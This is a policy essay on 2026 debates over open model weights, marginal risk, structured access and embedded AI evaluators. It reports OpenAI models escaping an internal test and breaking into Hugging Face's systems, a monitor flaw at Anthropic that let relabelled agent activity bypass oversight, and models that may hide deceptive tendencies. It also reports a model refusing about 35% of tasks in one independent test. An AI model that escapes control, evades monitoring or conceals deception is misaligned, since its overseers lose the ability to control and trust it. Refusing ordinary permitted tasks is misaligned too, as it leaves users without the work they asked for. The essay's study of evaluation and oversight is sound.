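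Anthropic had a good reason to keep some details secret, since describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. By 22 May, developers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. But Anthropic could have published error rates and comparisons with other tools in April without identifying any flaw.

On 9 June, about nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's safety filters, went to a small group of existing Mythos customers, according to AWS (2026). Anthropic had written 18 days earlier that no company had good enough safeguards. It may have been close to finishing adequate safeguards, or it may have lowered its standard, and outsiders had little evidence to tell which. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the developer Simon Willison had found the original risk credible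 and extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

Outsiders still had trouble verifying Fable 5's performance after its public release. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the model refused about 35% of the tasks in one independent test, and Anthropic's system switched to an older model partway through some of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have retained the secret questions. People with the weights could have run both tests privately on an unchanged model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders also couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's own best results, partly because those results relied on internal testing tools.

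Soon after the release, the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, and Anthropic complied by shutting both down for everyone. It restored them on 1 July. Whether or not the order was justified, no government could have done the same to a model that people had already downloaded.

### Marginal risk

A dangerous model adds little danger if criminals already have tools that are just as good. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, that people assess marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Their framework has six steps:

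- identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how
- estimate the risk that exists without open models
- describe the existing defences
- look for evidence that open models add to the risk
- ask how easily people could defend against the addition
- state the uncertainties and assumptions

They applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not done enough to establish the marginal risk. But they also found good evidence that open image generators had made it easier to create sexual images of people without their consent, so the framework does not always favour release.

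Marginal risk also shrinks with time, because another developer may soon release an equally capable open-weight model. A rough formula is:

**harm avoided ≈ extra monthly harm from release × months until an equally capable open-weight model exists**

Several groups have estimated how many months open-weight models trail closed models in hacking ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and a closed model from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight models*, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

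Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model's weights would cause an extra $20 million of damage a month and bring $25 million a month in benefits. Withholding the weights would avoid $80 million to $140 million of damage with AISI's range of four to seven months, or $120 million to $140 million with Epoch AI's range. Because the monthly benefits exceed the monthly damage, the developer should release the weights in either case. In this simple model, the length of the gap affects how much is at stake, but not which choice is better.

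Giving defenders time to patch software changes that. If repairs made during the delay cut later damage by a hypothetical $5 million a month for a year, withholding would avoid another $60 million. A longer gap would allow more repairs, strengthening the case for withholding. The formula also assumes that the developer's decision doesn't affect the gap, although competitors can train their models on the answers of a model they can use. And it treats harm as a steady monthly amount, which poorly describes a single disaster such as an engineered pandemic.

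In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (June 2026) argued that open-weight models were catching up too quickly for restrictions on Mythos to matter. AISI estimated that one would match Mythos Preview between August and November, but warned that its results might not hold for such a large jump in ability. Even a four-month delay is useful if defenders repair software during that time, so the debate was not moot. Slow repair is a better argument against relying on delay. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each, so developers need to get fixes to users quickly.

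There is less evidence of marginal risk in biology. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with help from AI models or with the internet alone. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core set of tasks, not a significant difference. Measuring marginal risk requires this kind of comparison with the tools people already use.

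The result is only mildly reassuring. So few people completed the tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. The models dated from mid-2025, and the trial did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who may be better at using its advice.

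### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered restrictions. Twenty-five companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla, published a letter on 24 July urging the government not to crack down on open weights (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). According to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier company that had not signed.

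Both sides had money at stake. Restrictions would help companies that sell access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described warnings from critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, that safety rules could entrench those companies. On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Meta and Mistral have released open models of their own.

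In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about criminals, who would ignore the ban. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with limits on chip sales to China and action against companies that copy American models by training on their answers.

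Amodei disagreed with the signatories mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared it would help attackers more in biology, where someone might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while developing and distributing a defence took years. EleutherAI's reasoning about GPT-3 doesn't resolve this concern, because EleutherAI assumed a model too weak to cause a catastrophe.

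The same tests would probably be harder for open-weight models to pass. A closed model with a dangerous ability might pass because of its filters, but testers of an open model would have to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. Amodei's proposal could therefore prevent the open release of the most capable models, even though it is not a ban. He pointed to new training methods that might make open models safer, which would reduce the conflict between safety testing and open release if they work.

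Some campaigners want to stop such releases outright. In 2023, protesters led by Holly Elmore gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office to oppose what they called the "irreversible proliferation" of model weights. They were right that releasing weights is irreversible, which justifies caution about a model with new and poorly understood abilities. But it is a weak reason to withhold a model that only matches those people can already download.

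### Do open weights make developers accountable?

Companies that release model weights are not always open about other things. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, scored companies out of 100 for what they disclosed about their data, models and effects on users. IBM, which releases weights, came first with 95. But DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, scored 32, 31 and 26, below Anthropic at 46, Google at 41 and OpenAI at 35. Closed developers did not always score higher, since xAI got 14.

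Critics use the term "open-washing" for calling a model open while keeping its training data secret. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) examined more than 40 systems in *Rethinking open source generative AI* and found that many companies advertised openness but released little beyond the weights. Without the data, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it, or on private or copyrighted material. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that such an exemption gives companies a reason to use the word "open" loosely.

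Open weights let outsiders test a model and publish the results without the developer's permission. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks in its tests, and Z.ai could not revoke SaferAI's access or edit the finding. Evaluators of closed models depend much more on the developer's cooperation. But SaferAI could not tell from the weights whether Z.ai had known about the problem before release, and Z.ai could not have recalled the downloaded copies even if the finding had changed its mind about releasing the model.

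## Giving selected outsiders access, and who controls what they publish

### Structured access

SaferAI could test GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission, but outsiders who want to examine a closed model depend on its developer. In 2022 Toby Shevlane of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed a compromise called structured access, in which people can use a model while the developer keeps the weights. Users can't remove the model's restrictions or copy it, so the developer can allow safe uses while blocking dangerous ones.

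Access on these terms usually suits ordinary users better than auditors. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will miss serious problems. A model that behaves well in thousands of trials may still fail on a prompt nobody tried. Auditors could search for such failures more systematically if they could inspect and retrain the model, as people with the weights can. Casper's group also wanted auditors to see the training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

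Researchers who have no agreement with a company are still bound by its terms of service, which commonly forbid getting around a model's safeguards. Safety researchers often have to try this, and the company may then close their accounts or threaten to sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a "safe harbor", a commitment not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Many software companies make a similar promise to people who look for security flaws. A safe harbor would make it safer for researchers to use the access they already have, but it would not give them deeper access.

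In January 2026 a group led by Jacob Charnock proposed three levels for describing evaluators' access to a model. At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model and get minimal information about it. At the middle level they get partial access to its internals and substantial information, and at the highest they get full access and comprehensive information. Readers could use these labels to tell a thorough examination from a few days of prompting, even when a company calls both "external testing". The proposal doesn't oblige companies to offer any of this access.

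Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a test loses its value if the developer learns the questions, because the developer could train its next model on them. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified test on Fable 5, which shows that this concern can stop an evaluation.

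### Evaluators inside the company

Even outsiders with full access to a finished model will miss much of what can go wrong. A tendency to deceive might grow during training and then suddenly disappear from the test results. The developer may have removed it, or the model may have learned to hide it, but someone who sees only the final version won't know to ask which happened.

Testing before release also comes too late for risks inside the company. Developers use their strongest models to write code and run experiments, and may never release some of them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. How much damage a model can do in such a case depends on its permissions and on whether anyone is watching, which are not properties of the model.

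*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends embedded evaluators, who usually work in the AI company's offices with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. US nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already have resident inspectors.

METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity that carried a particular label, and changing one setting changed the label, which let the agent's activity bypass the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider with only a copy of the model probably would not have found it.

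Having evaluators work on site, using company computers in a supervised room, can also protect secrets because the company doesn't have to send sensitive material over the internet. Evaluators will still remember what they saw, and a rival might hire them. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor, like the one-year limit on some US bank examiners taking jobs at banks they have supervised. A developer's own employees can often move straight to a rival, so evaluators under such a rule might be the smaller risk.

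Employees may speak less freely when an evaluator is present, and a company can prepare for a visit if it knows the date. Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would make it harder to keep up a pretence. But evaluators who spend years in the same office may come to see things as the company does.

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies endorsed the idea. More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, replied with a letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Published on 18 September, it set five conditions:

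- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
- **Several viewpoints.** Companies embed more than one organisation, with different expertise, and let evaluators publish their disagreements with each other and with employees.
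- **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the board, and companies can redact only for a limited time and to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Companies don't punish unflattering conclusions with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that survives such conclusions.
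- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, and can talk to staff one to one.

The signatories added that embedding should complement wider access for independent researchers. Otherwise, a company could admit a few evaluators and use their presence as a reason to refuse everyone else.

### Editorial freedom, promised and negotiated

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. The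 negotiators were discussing whether company employees should watch evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't seek approval over whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

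Anthropic concedes a lot in its answer, because a right to approve a report is editorial control, and a new evaluator hoping for more work is in a weak position to resist it. OpenAI's answer is more consistent with its promise, as long as the cuts stay narrow.

Exceptions for commercially sensitive information may not stay narrow. Amodei's proposal allowed companies to redact such information, though not findings that were merely unfavourable. Another person with experience of the companies told Reuters that their most valuable intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, an evaluator may need to describe a training method in order to explain why it encourages cheating, but a competitor could use those details to copy the method. A company could therefore keep its promise in good faith and still remove the information that matters most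 for judging the risk.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The companies could limit the evidence METR presented but could not rewrite its conclusions. METR says it wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence. Charnock and colleagues add that METR did not need approval for the public report itself.

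Evaluators also accept limits on what they say outside their reports. In an internal policy it has published, METR (2026) tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and restricts knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers involved, who refer to them by codename. Companies would probably not give METR access without such rules, but the rules mean that the public can't take an evaluator's silence about a company as reassurance.

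### The Apollo pilot at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. Apollo's terms are unusually clear because it published them. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models could secretly work against the company. They will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether hard tests can provoke it, whether it has already happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect it from the models' reasoning. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on testing, internal use and detection. In both, Apollo will describe its methods and conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess.

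OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This right is valuable because it lets readers put less trust in a reassuring conclusion when its main evidence is missing, and gives OpenAI a reason not to cut more than it needs to.

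The rule on publishing what employees say is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says the team ignored several alerts, and no record confirms it. If OpenAI won't attest to the statement, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it presumably can't repeat what the engineer said.

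This rule is defensible because employees misremember, speak loosely and sometimes hold grudges, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. But conversations with staff are most useful when there is no written record, which is also when they are hardest to confirm independently. Asking for an attestation may also reveal who talked. After October's dismissals at OpenAI, employees may well prefer to say nothing.

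The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised on 12 September. In its announcement, OpenAI instead offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". For Apollo, these include selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data and records of flagged behaviour. That is far more than outsiders had a year earlier, but OpenAI still chooses what to share. Mowshowitz hoped that the pilot would lead to fuller access.

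### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

An evaluator with complete editorial freedom could still publish only a verdict, such as "the safeguards are adequate". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this would be a mistake because the science is in a poor state (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. An auditor can check accounts against accounting rules, but AI evaluators don't have comparable rules yet. Cotra therefore wants them to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

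She expects three benefits. Companies could learn about each other's safety work in enough detail to try it themselves, which competitors find hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than employees do, could join the debate over safety standards. The public could judge the evaluators, since an overly friendly one would have to show how it reached its conclusion.

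Cotra's example is the report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, on the Hugging Face incident. It explained the investigators' methods, but not their prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader's interpretation of what it means is "about as good as mine".

That is probably too generous to the report. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. They did push back. Their planned two-day visit grew to six days, and they asked for a fuller set of the agents' records after finding limitations in the first one. But readers see the investigators' selection from the material OpenAI supplied, and can't tell what a different selection would have shown.

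OpenAI also influenced the final text. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the investigators disclosed that OpenAI could remove non-public information and that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after its comments. They said that, apart from exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions. Readers have to take the investigators' word on what the changes did, but the changes aren't evidence of a whitewash, because comments from the subject of a report often correct real errors.

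Outsiders should also delay publishing some evidence. If METR had publicly described the hole in Anthropic's monitoring before it was fixed, the description could have helped an intruder or an AI agent avoid detection. Cotra's position is compatible with a delay like the one used in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It would be harder to reconcile with a company treating every detail of its monitoring as permanently sensitive.

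### The evaluators' own interests

Publishing evidence helps only if evaluators look hard for it. Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that they are independent enough to do so, because they depend on the AI industry for money and careers. He argued in late November that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations and staff who move back and forth.

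People involved in the Forum answered Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, its 19-page standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently did or are about to. One of the people who assessed Anthropic before its planned stock market listing was discussing a job there, and the evaluators could still correctly answer "no". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this case, so METR apparently did not hide it, but he complains that the standard's question didn't cover it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years.

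He also notes that the standard doesn't expressly forbid a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from doing the assessment. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

The funding data give him some support. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Companies had done 68% internally. The same few outside evaluators kept appearing, and some had received money from the developers they were helping to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplied much of the funding. None of this shows that an evaluator softened a finding, and METR's report on Anthropic's monitoring suggests that evaluators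 with industry ties can still embarrass a company.

Charnock and colleagues argue that so few people have the necessary skills that excluding everyone with past ties to AI companies would leave hardly anyone to do the work. They recommend disclosure and, where possible, waiting periods and rotation. This shortage is a good reason to tolerate former employees, but it hardly justifies letting someone evaluate a company while negotiating a job there.

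A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. An evaluator could then criticise one company without losing its whole income. The evaluator would still depend on the industry as a group, and on each company's willingness to grant it access again. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 can't address the pressure to keep that access at all, and no voluntary standard easily could.

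### Whether governments do better

Government testers don't need a developer's money, and a legislature can give them the power to demand access, but many lack that power. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also works through voluntary agreements, as Tech Policy Press explains.

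In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration finished a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. These companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute. The companies under review therefore know the rules, while the public and most of their smaller competitors don't. The Next Web described how a mandatory 90-day review had earlier become a voluntary 30-day one.

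People who disagree on most other issues objected to the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Nolan (2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public view. More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

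Officials may have a good reason to hide part of the review process. Test questions have to stay secret to be useful, and an attacker could use a list of the abilities that most worry the government as a guide. But this doesn't justify hiding which models qualify for review, who decides, or what happens when a model fails. The secrecy may also weaken the reviews, since Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

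Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, the code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". It makes exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a company that searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Because the code is public, a journalist or rival can ask whether a company met this requirement, whereas nobody outside the American process can ask the equivalent question there.

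The Code is weaker on publication. The company chooses the evaluator and sends its full report on the model to the EU's AI Office, while the public may get only a summary with sensitive passages removed. European officials can therefore see evidence that scientists there can't. But unlike most private evaluators, the AI Office doesn't need the company's goodwill to keep doing its work.

Illinois has gone further than the US government with SB 315 (2026), which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's safety requirements. Developers can't decline the audit, but they still choose and pay the auditor.
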